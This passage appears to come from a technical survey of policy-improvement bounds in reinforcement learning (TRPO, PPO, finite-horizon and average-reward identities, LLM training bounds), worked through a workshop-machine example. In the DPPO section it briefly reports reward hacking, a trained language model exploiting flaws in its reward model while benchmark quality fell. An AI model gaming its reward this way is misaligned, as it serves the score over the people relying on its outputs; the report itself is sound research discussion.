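What remains is a limit on the damage. The old policy always satisfies the constraint and has a surrogate of zero, so an exact solution has a surrogate of at least zero. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and Achiam and colleagues combine this with Pinsker's inequality to get

J(π') − J(π) ≥ −√(2δ) γm/(1−γ)².

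This allows a large fall in the score. With γ = 0.99, a machine that the operator currently runs hard half the time scores 107.8. With δ = 0.01, the exact TRPO update raises the share of hard running to 58.3 percent and the score to 111.1, but the formula guarantees only that the score will not fall by more than 67. For the average-distance bound to guarantee an improvement, the workshop would have to change the share by less than about half a percentage point.

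The bound in Achiam and colleagues also holds with any function f in place of V_π, if the average temporal-difference errors of f replace the expected advantages. An inaccurate value network therefore does not by itself invalidate the guarantee, provided that the surrogate and m are computed for that f. But computing them exactly requires averages over all possible runs and a maximum over all states, and a program has only a finite sample. Kakade and Langford allow for this sampling error, which is why thirds of ε appear in their algorithm. Schulman and colleagues say that the same arguments would carry over to their setting but omit them for simplicity.

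The evidence that TRPO works is therefore experimental. In simulation, it learned swimming, hopping and walking gaits from scratch. The natural policy gradient, a closely related method that uses a fixed penalty on divergence instead of a fixed limit, did not learn to hop or walk forward. These results are averages over five runs. Theory favors limiting the largest divergence, but this was practical only on the small task of balancing a pole on a cart, where learning was somewhat slower. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, with one run per game. The experiments support limiting the size of each update, but they cannot show that a given update on a new problem will be an improvement.

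Proximal policy optimization (PPO) simplifies further, as *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (2023) describes, by replacing the constraint with a limit on the probability ratio. With w = π'(a | s)/π(a | s) and an estimated advantage Â, each recorded step contributes

min( wÂ, clip(w, 1−c, 1+c) Â ),

where "clip" moves w to the nearest value between 1−c and 1+c. If the advantage is positive, raising the probability of the action brings no further benefit once w passes 1+c. For the machine that runs hard half the time, the common choice c = 0.2 removes any incentive to go beyond 60 percent. That is again far more than the bound certifies at γ = 0.99.

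Clipping does not keep the policy inside that range. The objective is flat beyond 60 percent, so optimizing it does not bring the policy back if it overshoots. Overshooting is easy in a neural network because changes that suit one state also alter the action probabilities in others. Clipping also applies only to recorded states and actions, whereas the TRPO theorem requires a limit in every state.

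The theorem still motivates new methods. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend it to language models whose weights or internal signals are slightly disturbed, for example by pruning. They then train agents with PPO's clipped objective and estimated advantages, so the improvement guarantee does not carry over to the trained agents.

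### Discount factors close to 1

All of these bounds get worse as γ approaches 1. For the machine, starting from "always gentle", the average-distance bound becomes

J(π') − J(π) ≥ L_π(π') × [ 1 − 2γα/(1−γ) ],

where α is the share of hard running. It certifies an improvement only if α is below (1−γ)/(2γ). The other bounds have limits that shrink in much the same way:

| Bound | Certified share of hard running, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
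|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | below 0.084 | below 0.0073 |
| TRPO, largest distance | below 0.024 | below 0.0021 |
| Average distance | below 0.056 | below 0.0051 |
| Average distance with span | below 0.111 | below 0.0101 |

Every share up to 1 actually improves on the old policy at both discount factors. The oldest bound does better here than two of its successors because it keeps the denominator 1 − γ(1−α), which they relax to 1−γ. The later two also cover policies that are not mixtures.

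The certified step shrinks as γ rises, but the real gain does not shrink with it. Switching to "always hard" gains 4.82 at γ = 0.9 and 42.3 at γ = 0.99, or 0.48 and 0.42 per step after multiplying by 1−γ to make them comparable. Yet the largest gain the average-distance bound can guarantee in one update falls slightly, from 0.086 to 0.071, and the number of updates needed to reach "always hard" rises from 36 to 396.

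Zhang and Ross prove that, for a fixed pair of different policies, the lower bounds from TRPO and from Achiam and colleagues both go to minus infinity as γ approaches 1, even after multiplication by 1−γ. The true difference, scaled in the same way, tends to the finite difference in average reward. Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, add that practitioners work with γ close to 1, where TRPO and its variants perform best. The published experiments use 0.99 and 0.995.

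The weak point is the inequality for the shift in occupancy. For small changes to the gentle policy at γ = 0.9, it overstates the machine's true shift by a factor of 32. A factor of 5 arises because the inequality allows for a different action changing the next state completely, whereas running the machine hard raises the chance of a breakdown by only 0.2. The other 6.4 arises because it allows for the displaced probability persisting until discounting removes it. In this machine, breakdowns and repairs shrink the displacement to 0.4 of its size at every step, even without discounting. At γ = 0.99 the factor of 5 is unchanged, but the 6.4 grows to 60. Dai and Gluzman replace 1/(1−γ) with a measure of how quickly the chain's distribution stops depending on its earlier states, and their bound stays finite at γ = 1.

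## Finite horizons and the growth of error with episode length

The discounted bounds get worse as γ approaches 1 because they allow for an unlimited number of steps. Many tasks end after a fixed number of steps H, and for these the performance-difference identity needs no discounting. Write V_{π,h}(s) for the expected total reward from step h to the end, when the process is in state s at step h and follows π. Define Q_{π,h} and the advantage A_{π,h} = Q_{π,h} − V_{π,h} in the same way. Then

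J(π') − J(π) = Σ_{h=1}^{H} E[ A_{π,h}(s_h, a_h) ], with s_h and a_h from runs of the new policy π'.

The proof telescopes as before. On any run of π', set V_{π,H+1} to zero, since nothing follows the last step, and write

r₁ + … + r_H = V_{π,1}(s₁) + Σ_h [ r_h + V_{π,h+1}(s_{h+1}) − V_{π,h}(s_h) ].

Averaging over runs gives the identity, as in the discounted case, but the sum is finite, so no leftover term has to go to zero. The proof still works if rewards and transition probabilities change from step to step.

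The terms below are for the workshop machine over three steps, where the old policy is "always gentle" and the new policy is "always hard."

| Step | Advantage of hard | Chance of working, hard | Chance of working, gentle | True gain | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Total | | | | 1.92 | 2.30 |

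The surrogate is again too high because it uses the states the machine visits when run gently. Far from the end of a longer episode, a breakdown reduces the gently run machine's future reward by 5/3. Running hard raises the chance of a breakdown by 0.2, so the advantage of running hard tends to 1 − 0.2 × 5/3 = 2/3.

### Why everything carries a time index

The identity pairs each step's advantage with the same step's state distribution, so averaging the advantages over time first gives a wrong answer. The hard-run machine works for 2.34 steps in expectation, and the three advantages average 0.84. Multiplying these gives 1.97, but the correct value is 1.92.

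Policies need a time index too, because the best action can depend on how many steps remain. If repairs succeed with probability only 0.05, for example, the best plan is to run the machine gently until five steps remain and then run it hard. A policy that depends only on whether the machine is working cannot implement this plan.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2024) say in *e-COP* that this dependence on time is why the earlier discounted and average-reward lemmas do not apply to episodes. They present the finite-horizon identity as new and use it to build a method for limiting costs. But the identity already appears in Kakade's doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), as the performance difference lemma (Lemma 5.2.1). Kakade applies it to policies with a separate decision rule for each of T steps.

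Kakade's algorithm chooses a rule for each step, working backwards from the last to the first. Q_{π,h} depends only on the rules after step h, so once the algorithm has chosen the rule for step h, its choices at earlier steps cannot change the advantages at step h. But when a discounted policy uses one rule for all times, changing the rule changes every Q at once, and even an exact greedy update need not bring any advantage to zero.

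Suppose the algorithm picks the action with the largest estimated Q, and the estimates in state s at step h are off by at most e_h(s). No action there can then have an advantage above 2e_h(s), and the identity gives, for any comparison policy π*,

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 2 Σ_h E[ e_h(s_h) ], with s_h from runs of π*.

This bound contains the average error over the states π* visits, whereas the usual bounds for discounted approximate methods contain the largest error in any state. Kakade also points out that this bound has one factor of the horizon instead of two. But nobody knows in advance which states a good policy visits.

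In this order, switching the machine's step 3 to hard gains 0.86 × 1.00, switching step 2 then gains 0.90 × 0.60, and switching step 1 gains 1 × 0.52, for the same total of 1.92. The states now come from running the machine under the gentle policy, and the advantages come from the hard policy's values, so this is the finite-horizon identity with the two policies swapped.

### The quadratic bound

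To see how the surrogate's error grows with episode length, take a task whose total reward lies between 0 and 1. Let α be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state.

Both policies start from the same states, and each step adds at most α to the distance between their state distributions, so at step h the distance is at most (h−1)α. Single advantages are at most 1 in size, so the new policy's expected advantage is at most 2α. By the same argument as in the discounted case, the surrogate's error at step h is at most 2 × 2α × (h−1)α. Adding up over the episode gives

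|J(π') − J(π) − L_π(π')| ≤ 2H(H−1)α².

This is known as the T² bound in papers where T denotes the horizon. The 2α could be replaced by α, halving the bound, because every Q lies between 0 and 1 and so its averages under two distributions at distance α differ by at most α. If the reward at each step can be as large as 1, advantages can be as large as the number of steps left, and the bound grows with the cube of the horizon.

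For the machine, we can replace 2α with the exact expected advantages at each step. The last column below gives the shares of hard running for which this version guarantees an improvement on "always gentle". The other columns are for a full switch to "always hard".

| Steps | True gain | Surrogate | Error | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.92 | 2.30 | 0.38 | below 0.41 |
| 10 | 4.83 | 6.20 | 1.38 | below 0.090 |
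| 100 | 42.3 | 56.2 | 13.9 | below 0.0084 |

The actual error grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, not to its square. The bound assumes that the two policies' state distributions keep diverging, but breakdowns and repairs keep the machine's probability of working under one policy within 0.22 of its probability under the other.

### Imitation learning

Imitation learning shows when quadratic growth is real. Suppose a program has learned to copy an expert and, in the states the expert visits, its choices are at an average distance ε from the expert's. Each step pays between 0 and 1. With the expert's policy as π' and the program's as π, as before, the expected advantage at step h is at most ε times the number of steps left, so

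J(expert) − J(program) ≤ ε × (H + (H−1) + … + 1) = εH(H+1)/2.

Some tasks come close to this bound. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step until the first mistake and 0 from then on. A policy with a 1 percent chance of error at each step loses 0.53 on average over 10 steps, where the bound is 0.55, and 37 over 100 steps, where the bound is 50.5.

The swapped identity gives a linear rate under different assumptions. It takes the states from the program and the advantages from the expert's values. If a wrong action costs at most u when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε now measures disagreement in the states the program itself reaches, then

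J(expert) − J(program) ≤ uεH.

This version requires asking the expert what to do in the states the program reaches, because a recording of the expert does not contain them. A single mistake must also do little damage. In the job that ends at the first mistake, u is as large as H and the error again grows quadratically with H. In the machine example, with an expert who always runs the machine hard, one gentle step lowers the total reward by at most 1. An operator who copies the expert but runs the machine gently one time in a hundred loses only about 0.32 over 100 steps.

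### Text as an episode

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When developers train it by reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The state therefore includes the time step, so one network can serve as the policy for every step. The reward usually comes once, at the end, for example from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem. Developers do not want to value a correct answer less because it is longer, so they set γ to 1.

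*Fibration Policy Optimization* proves that at γ = 1 the trust region in TRPO's theorem contains only the old policy, because the region's radius is proportional to (1−γ)/γ. This result comes from the discounted bound, since the quadratic bound above remains finite if responses have at most H tokens.

But the theorem permits only tiny steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, the surrogate is at most Hα, so it can exceed the penalty only if α is below 1/(2(H−1)). For a response of 4,096 tokens, this limit is about 0.00012. *Fibration Policy Optimization* estimates that GSPO, which clips one probability ratio for the whole response, trains stably at an average distance of about 0.014. That is more than 100 times the limit, although the theorem limits the largest distance in any state, not the average.

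The effect of an old breakdown on the machine's state fades, but two responses that differ in one early token stay in different states, because the state includes every token written so far. The distance between the two policies' distributions over partial responses can therefore never decrease as the responses get longer. A model may still recover from a bad start and reach the right answer, but that recovery is reflected in the advantages, not in the states.

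### Tighter bounds for long responses

The policy that generates the text also differs from the policy being trained, even before any update. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three causes. Developers generate text with software built for speed and compute updates with different software, and the two programs round numbers differently. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, a rounding difference can change which subnetworks process a token. The weights used for generation are also often a few updates old.

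Their worked example has 4,096 tokens, rewards between 0 and 1, and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at any token. By Pinsker's inequality, α² is at most half the divergence, so the quadratic bound becomes 4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001, or about 1,677. The quantity being bounded cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not restrict it.

Li and colleagues improve the estimate of how far the distributions over partial responses drift apart in three ways. First, they cap the sum (h−1)α at 1, the largest possible total variation distance, which the sum reaches after 142 tokens in the example. Second, they add up KL divergences, which accumulate exactly from token to token, and apply Pinsker's inequality only to the total, so the estimate grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Third, they measure the divergence between whole responses, which limits the drift at every position.

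| Limit on the drift | Growth with length | Bound from KL alone | Bound with distances measured too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of token distances | H² | 1,677 | 839 |
| The same, stopped at 1 | H | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Sum of KL divergences | H^{3/2} | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Divergence of whole responses | H | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The growth rates hold when responses are long enough for the cap to matter. For the third row, responses must also be short enough that the square-root limit stays below 1. The last row also assumes a KL divergence of 0.01 between whole responses. If every token had the maximum divergence of 0.0001, the total would be 0.41, so the average token's divergence must be about 40 times smaller than the maximum. A fifth bound has two factors, one of which uses the average distance at each position instead of the largest distance. This helps when a few tokens account for most of the divergence.

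The bound of 4.1 exceeds the largest possible reward, although the paper describes its guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long responses. The example also sets the distance between whole responses at 0.05, and since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected rewards of the two policies can differ by at most 0.05. The surrogate would have to exceed 4.1 to certify an improvement, which is more than 80 times the largest possible gain. The square-root bound would fall below 1 at this length only if the largest KL divergence at any token were under 0.000003.

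### Dropping whole responses

All of these bounds require a limit on the largest divergence at any token the model could reach, which PPO's clipping does not provide. PPO also fails to clip when the advantage is negative and the probability ratio is large. For example, if the generating software gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. If the response scored badly, this rounding difference produces a very large update.

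Li and colleagues propose leaving out every response in which the KL divergence at any token exceeds a limit. The program stores the generating policy's probabilities for the full vocabulary so that it can compute the divergence exactly. Dropping only the tokens above the limit would change the update but not how far apart the two policies are.

The same objection applies to dropping responses, as the paper acknowledges. The filter removes nothing if the limit holds everywhere, and if the limit fails anywhere, the bound does not apply even after filtering. Filtering is useful for testing the assumption and protecting against destructive updates. The paper recommends checking that at least 70 percent of responses pass, though strictly a single rejected response disproves the assumption.

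The paper does derive a guarantee without the assumption. This guarantee subtracts the share of rejected responses and two other terms from the surrogate. If 30 percent of responses are rejected, the penalty for rejection alone is 0.3, on a scale where the best possible score is 1.

Filtering also rejects long responses more often than short ones. If each token independently has a 0.01 percent chance of exceeding the limit, 95 percent of 500-token responses pass but only 66 percent of 4,096-token ones. The paper offers variants that reduce this bias by averaging the disagreement over the response, but their guarantees are weaker.

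Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2025, a competition for American school students. Training was stable with either a limit of 0.05 on the largest KL divergence in a response or a limit of 0.001 on the average. Training was less stable with PPO's clipping than with no clipping. When the researchers doubled the limits to 0.1 and 0.002, training was stable only when both were applied. The paper shows these results as training curves for one model.

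The limit of 0.05 is 500 times the divergence in the worked example. At 4,096 tokens, the bounds that use only this limit would allow an error of about 2,580. Training enforces a threshold that works in practice, but the theorem does not certify any of the updates.

### Limiting probability shifts instead of ratios

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, start from a different form of the identity. Write w_t for the ratio of the new policy's probability of token t to the old policy's, and R for the reward of the whole response. Multiplying all the ratios together reweights old responses into new ones, so the gain is the old policy's average of R × (w₁w₂…w_H − 1). Expanding this product one token at a time gives

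Let R be the total reward of an episode of H steps, and let w_t = π'(a_t | s_t) / π(a_t | s_t) be the ratio of the probabilities that the new policy π' and the old policy π assign to the action taken at step t. The difference in expected return is then J(π') − J(π) = L − E_π[ R Σ_t (w_t − 1)(1 − w_{t+1}…w_H) ], where L = E_π[ R Σ_t (w_t − 1) ] and the product w_{t+1}…w_H is 1 when t = H. L is the first-order estimate of the difference, and the expectation subtracted from it is the estimate's error.

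L is again the surrogate. Before the split into L and an error term, the expansion takes the beginning of each response from the old policy and the continuation from the new one, which is the backward order from the machine example. The error therefore comes from using the old policy's values for the continuation. At each position, it depends on the number of tokens still to come instead of the number already written, but the sum over all positions is the same, so the bound is still 2R_max H(H−1)α², where R_max is the largest absolute reward.

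Qi and colleagues add a second bound that avoids the square:

J(π') − J(π) ≥ L − 4R_max D, where D = Σ_t E_π[ D_TV(π', π)(s_t) ].

They recommend this bound for long responses, but it can never certify an improvement. The surrogate L is at most 2R_max D, so the right-hand side is at most −2R_max D, and the old policy maximises it. The bound also adds nothing as a limit on losses, because the distance between whole responses is at most D, which alone implies that the expected reward cannot fall by more than 2R_max D.

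The criticism of PPO does not depend on these bounds. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips the update, even though only about 1 percent of the probability mass has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 19 percent of the mass has moved, but the ratio is 0.81, which is within the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. PPO therefore restricts changes to rare tokens but can allow large changes to common ones.

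Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) blocks an update at a token when the policy has already moved too far there and the update would move it further. To save memory, the main version estimates the total variation distance from the sampled token alone, as the change in that token's probability. This estimate never exceeds the true distance, so a token can pass the check even when the true distance is over the limit. The limit is 0.15 or 0.2. At 0.2, with the 16,384-token responses allowed in some experiments, the quadratic penalty is about 21 million times the largest reward, so DPPO's limit, like PPO's, is a heuristic.

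The experiments give good reasons for some limit. In one test, the researchers trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach a perfect score. DPPO came close, while methods without a trust region collapsed even at a very low learning rate. DPPO also collapsed when the researchers measured distance from probabilities recomputed by the training software. This fits the theory, in which the distance that matters is from the policy that actually generated the data.

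To prevent the collapse, it was enough to block updates that lowered the probability of a token in a poorly scored response by 0.5 or more. These made up at most 0.5 percent of all updates. Blocking only reductions of 0.8 or more did not prevent the collapse.

In five larger runs on mathematics, DPPO learned faster and reached higher final performance than GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to score well on a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark of answer quality.

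| Model | Reward at step 150 | Reward at step 450 | AlpacaEval win rate at step 150, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 59.39% |
| GRPO | 36.70 | 45.24 | 77.05% |
| DPPO | 51.32 | 70.27 | 80.90% |

The researchers report the benchmark score at step 150 because later versions of the model scored worse, even as the reward kept rising. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward. Even a guarantee that every update improves J would not have prevented it, since J measures only the training reward.

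### When the reward has no lower limit

The bounds above all scale with the largest reward or advantage in absolute value, which can be infinite when a small model learns from a larger one. In on-policy distillation, the student generates a response, and its reward at each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to its own. As the teacher's probability for a token approaches zero, the reward goes to minus infinity.

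*Trust Region Policy Distillation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the teacher with a mixture that has weight β on the teacher and 1−β on the student. The reward becomes ln(1 − β + βw), where w is the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. This reward cannot fall below ln(1−β), which is −0.69 at β = 0.5. The mixture has the same form as the update in conservative policy iteration, but it serves only as a target for the student.

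The method raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 25.84 percentage points over standard on-policy distillation. Xie and colleagues also derive an improvement guarantee, but the algorithm trains with PPO's clipped objective. It also credits each token with its own reward plus the average, rather than the sum, of the later rewards, so its advantages differ from those of the undiscounted score in the finite-horizon identity.

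## The identity for long-run average reward

The performance-difference identity for the long-run average reward, ρ, is simpler than the discounted one, but it requires a condition on the Markov chain that the discounted identity does not. For the workshop machine, ρ is 5/6 under "always gentle" and 5/4 under "always hard".

### Bias and relative action value

If the average is the same from every start, ρ cannot show whether one state is better than another. The bias can. It is the expected total by which rewards exceed the average from a given start:

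h_π(s) = E[ (r₀ − ρ(π)) + (r₁ − ρ(π)) + … ], starting in s and following π.

Under gentle running, the bias is 0.28 for a working machine and −1.39 for a broken one. The difference, 5/3, is the total reward the workshop loses from a breakdown before its effect wears off.

The bias satisfies the average-reward Bellman equation, also known as the Poisson equation:

ρ(π) + h_π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) h_π(s') ].

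For the broken machine, the equation is 5/6 + h(broken) = 0.5 h(working) + 0.5 h(broken), which gives the gap of 5/3. The equation still holds if the same constant is added to h in every state, so it alone does not determine h. Cao and Zhang (2005), in *The nth-Order Bias Optimality for Multi-chain Markov Decision Processes*, use "potential" for any solution and "bias" for the one that averages to zero over the policy's long-run states. The identity depends only on differences in h, so it holds with any potential.

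The relative action value and the average-reward advantage are then

Q̄_π(s, a) = r(s, a) − ρ(π) + Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) h_π(s'),

Ā_π(s, a) = Q̄_π(s, a) − h_π(s).

Running the machine hard has an advantage of 1 − 0.2 × 5/3 = 2/3, which the finite-horizon advantage approaches as the number of remaining steps grows.

### The identity and two proofs

A state is recurrent if the chain is certain to return to it, and transient otherwise. An MDP is unichain if every policy's chain has a single recurrent class (a set of recurrent states that can all reach each other) and possibly some transient states. It is ergodic if, under every policy, the chain can get from any state to any other and does not move through the states in a fixed cycle. The workshop machine is ergodic.

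In a unichain MDP, each policy has exactly one stationary distribution d_π. It gives the long-run share of time in each state, and one more step of the chain leaves it unchanged. The identity is

ρ(π') − ρ(π) = E[ Ā_π(s, a) ], with s drawn from d_π' and a from π'(· | s).

The identity has no factor 1/(1−γ) because ρ is a reward per step, not a total. Under the hard policy the machine works 5/8 of the time, so the gain is 5/8 × 2/3 = 0.417, which matches the difference between the two average rewards, 5/4 and 5/6. The surrogate uses the share of time the machine works under the gentle policy, 5/6, so it predicts a gain of 5/6 × 2/3 = 0.556.

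Zhang and Ross prove the identity in two ways. The first takes three lines. Average the advantage over the new policy's states and actions:

E[ Ā_π(s, a) ] = E[ r(s, a) ] − ρ(π) + E[ h_π(s') ] − E[ h_π(s) ].

The first term on the right is ρ(π'). The last two terms cancel because s' has the same distribution as s when s is drawn from the stationary distribution. This is the flow argument from the discounted case without the term for the starting state.

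Their second proof multiplies the discounted identity by 1−γ and lets γ approach 1. The discounted values themselves grow without limit, but Blackwell showed that V_π(s) − ρ(π)/(1−γ) tends to h_π(s). The large term is the same in every state, so it drops out of the advantage, and the discounted advantage tends to Ā_π. The machine's figures settle quickly:

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Average reward |
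|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a breakdown | 1.563 | 1.656 | 1.667 |
| Advantage of hard | 0.719 | 0.672 | 0.667 |
| Working share, always hard | 0.671 | 0.630 | 0.625 |
| True gain per step | 0.482 | 0.423 | 0.417 |
| Surrogate per step | 0.618 | 0.562 | 0.556 |

The exact quantities all have sensible limits, unlike the discounted bounds.

The identity also explains why, when the machine's repairs are slow, running hard is better under the discounted score but worse under the average score. When repairs succeed with probability 0.05, a breakdown loses 6.67 units of reward in the long run, so running hard has an advantage of 1 − 0.2 × 6.67 = −1/3. Discounting at γ = 0.9 reduces this loss to 4.26 and raises the advantage to +0.23. The sign changes at γ ≈ 0.952.

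Neither proof requires r to be a reward. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (Arda and Eryilmaz, 2026) states the identity for costs, and *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) states it for constrained MDPs under the unichain condition.

### Two lines of descent

Zhang and Ross present the identity as an extension of Kakade and Langford's lemma, and say that Even-Dar and colleagues (2009) and Neu and colleagues (2010) had proved similar results. But control theorists already had the formula. Cao and Guo (2004), in *A unified approach to Markov decision problems and performance sensitivity analysis*, review results that Cao had published in 2000 for ergodic chains, two years before Kakade and Langford's paper. One of them, in matrix notation, is

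ρ' − ρ = d' [ (r' + P'g) − (r + Pg) ].

Primes mark the new policy, d' is its stationary distribution as a row vector, and g is a potential of the old policy. By the Poisson equation, r + Pg equals ρ + g, so each entry of the bracketed vector is the new policy's expected advantage in that state. The review also contains a discounted version of the identity.

Cao and Guo use the formula to derive policy iteration, by the same argument as for discounted rewards. They also use it to derive the slope of the average reward, which at the old policy is again the slope of the surrogate. Howard had described policy iteration much earlier, in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960). Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, credit that book with introducing the average-reward setting.

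Cao (2009), in *Stochastic learning and optimization*, explains why such formulas matter to an engineer. An engineer can run a system under only one policy at a time, and can learn nothing about other policies from watching it without some knowledge of the system's structure, which the Markov model provides.

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour used the identity for a different purpose in *Online Markov Decision Processes* (2009). *Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration* (Hao, Lazic and colleagues, 2021) describes their setting as one where the transition probabilities are known but an adversary chooses the rewards. The 2009 method runs a separate learning algorithm in each state and gives it the current policy's action values as feedback. When π' is a fixed comparison policy, its stationary distribution stays the same while the learner's policy changes, so the identity implies that good performance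 in each state adds up to a good average reward.

### Chains that move in a cycle

Suppose a machine alternates between loading, which earns 0, and producing, which earns 2, so its average reward per step is 1. If it starts with loading, the running total of reward minus average is −1, 0, −1, 0, and so on, so the sum that defines the bias has no limit.

Cao and Zhang handle such periodic chains by averaging the running totals. The resulting biases, −1/2 for loading and +1/2 for producing, satisfy the Poisson equation. The stationary distribution assigns probability 1/2 to each state, even though the probability of loading at any given step is always 0 or 1. The three-line proof uses only the Poisson equation and stationarity, so the identity holds unchanged for periodic chains.

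### When the average depends on the start

The unichain condition is harder to drop. Suppose that each hard step has a 1 percent chance of wrecking the machine permanently and a 29 percent chance of an ordinary breakdown, and that the workshop cannot replace a wrecked machine. The gentle policy now has two recurrent classes. A machine that is working or under repair has an average reward of 5/6, and a wrecked one has an average of 0. Under the hard policy every machine ends up wrecked, so the average is 0 from every starting state. Switching from the gentle policy to the hard one therefore lowers the average reward from a working machine from 5/6 to 0.

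The simple identity predicts no change instead of this loss, because in the long run the hard policy spends all its time in the wrecked state, where the operator has no choice to make and the advantage is zero. If the bias averages to zero within each recurrent class, running hard has an advantage of 0.68 in the working state, and the surrogate is further off, predicting a gain of 0.57. The discounted score at γ = 0.9 is also higher for running hard, at 12.78 against 8.59, because the wreck usually comes too late to affect the score much.

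Cao and Guo give the form that works for any finite chain. Lee and Ryu credit them with the first performance-difference lemma for this multichain case, in which a policy may have several recurrent classes. Let ρ be a vector with one entry for each starting state, and let P'* be the limiting matrix, whose row for a given start contains the new policy's long-run share of time in each state. With r' for the new policy's expected rewards and h for the old policy's bias,

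ρ' − ρ = P'*( r' + P'h − h − ρ ) + ( P'* − I )ρ.

The proof uses P'*P' = P'*, so the terms in h cancel and the first part equals ρ' − P'*ρ. Adding the second part replaces P'*ρ with ρ, which leaves ρ' − ρ.

The entry of P'*ρ for a given start is the long-run average reward the workshop could expect if it ran the new policy for a very long time and then went back to the old one. The extra term measures how much running the new policy first changes the old policy's expected long-run average. Starting from a working machine, the term is 0 − 5/6, which is the whole loss. The term is zero if the old policy has the same average from every start, even if the new policy has several recurrent classes.

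We can also spread the extra term over time. Each hard step has a 1 percent chance of reducing the long-run average reward expected under the old policy from 5/6 to 0, an expected loss of 0.0083. A machine run hard lasts 100 such steps on average, so the total is again 0.833. Lee and Ryu write their version of the lemma this way. For recurrent states, it weights differences in relative action value by long-run shares of time. For transient states, it weights changes in the long-run average by the expected number of visits. Unlike Cao and Guo's form, it requires both policies to give every action positive probability, because all such policies have the same recurrent and transient states.

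Policy improvement now requires two checks. According to Cao and Guo, the average cannot fall from any start if

- no state's new action lowers the expected value of ρ after one step, and
- wherever the new action leaves that value unchanged, r' + P'h is at least r + Ph.

Running hard fails the first check because it lowers the expected value from 0.833 to 0.825, and the positive advantage of 0.68 cannot offset this drop. Policy iteration with both checks reaches an optimal policy in a finite number of updates. Cao and Guo report learning during review that their convergence proof follows the same algebra as a 1966 paper by Veinott.

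### Small changes with large effects

A policy that runs the machine hard one time in a million still wrecks it eventually. The average reward from the working state therefore drops from 5/6 to 0 as soon as the probability of running hard is above zero. Every trust region around the gentle policy, however small, contains policies with an average reward of 0. No bound on the loss that shrinks to zero with the distance between two policies can hold here, so guarantees of that kind for the average reward require assumptions that rule out such jumps.

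Lee and Ryu show that the jumps cannot occur among policies that give every action a positive probability. Their algorithm searches only policies that take each action with probability at least α, and no exact update lowers the average. They compare its results with the best policy that gives every action a positive probability. In one of their test problems, the best average under the restriction is (1−α)/(1+α), which is 0.82 at α = 0.1 and 0.98 at α = 0.01, compared with 1 without the restriction. This gap disappears as α shrinks, but the gap in the workshop remains because every policy in the restricted set eventually wrecks the machine and averages 0, and the search can never return "always gentle".

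Researchers disagree about how often this matters. Zhang and Ross say that most MDPs of practical interest are ergodic or unichain. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, consider irreversible choices pervasive in real systems, such as a robot going down a slope too steep to climb back up. It depends partly on whether the process restarts after a failure. A simulator that replaces every wrecked machine with a working one has a single recurrent class, but a workshop with one machine and no spare does not.

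An MDP need not be unichain even if every state can be reached from every other. Suppose an operator can walk between two machines of different quality at any time. The best achievable average reward is the same from either machine, but the policy of always staying at the current machine has two recurrent classes with different average rewards. Comparing another policy with this one requires the general formula.

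ρ is also harder to estimate from a log when the MDP has several recurrent classes. In a unichain MDP, one sufficiently long run is enough to estimate the average. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that in a multichain MDP, the average along a run converges to that of whichever class the run enters, and ρ for a given start weights those averages by the probability of entering each class. If a start leads to averages of 0 and 2 with equal probability, its ρ is 1, but no single run has a long-run average of 1. Yu and Heidt let their learning method use several runs because one run may never visit some of the states that matter.

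## How mixing limits the shift in long-run state frequencies

The bound on the surrogate's error for the average reward is again proportional to the distance between the two policies' state distributions, so it depends on how far the stationary distribution can move when the policy changes a little. A single irreversible action can cause a large shift however small the policy change is, so we assume from here on that every policy's chain has one recurrent class.

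### The perturbation identity

Write d and d' for the two stationary distributions as row vectors, P and P' for the two transition matrices, and 1 for a column of ones. Since d'P' = d' and dP = d,

(d' − d)(I − P') = dP' − d = d(P' − P).

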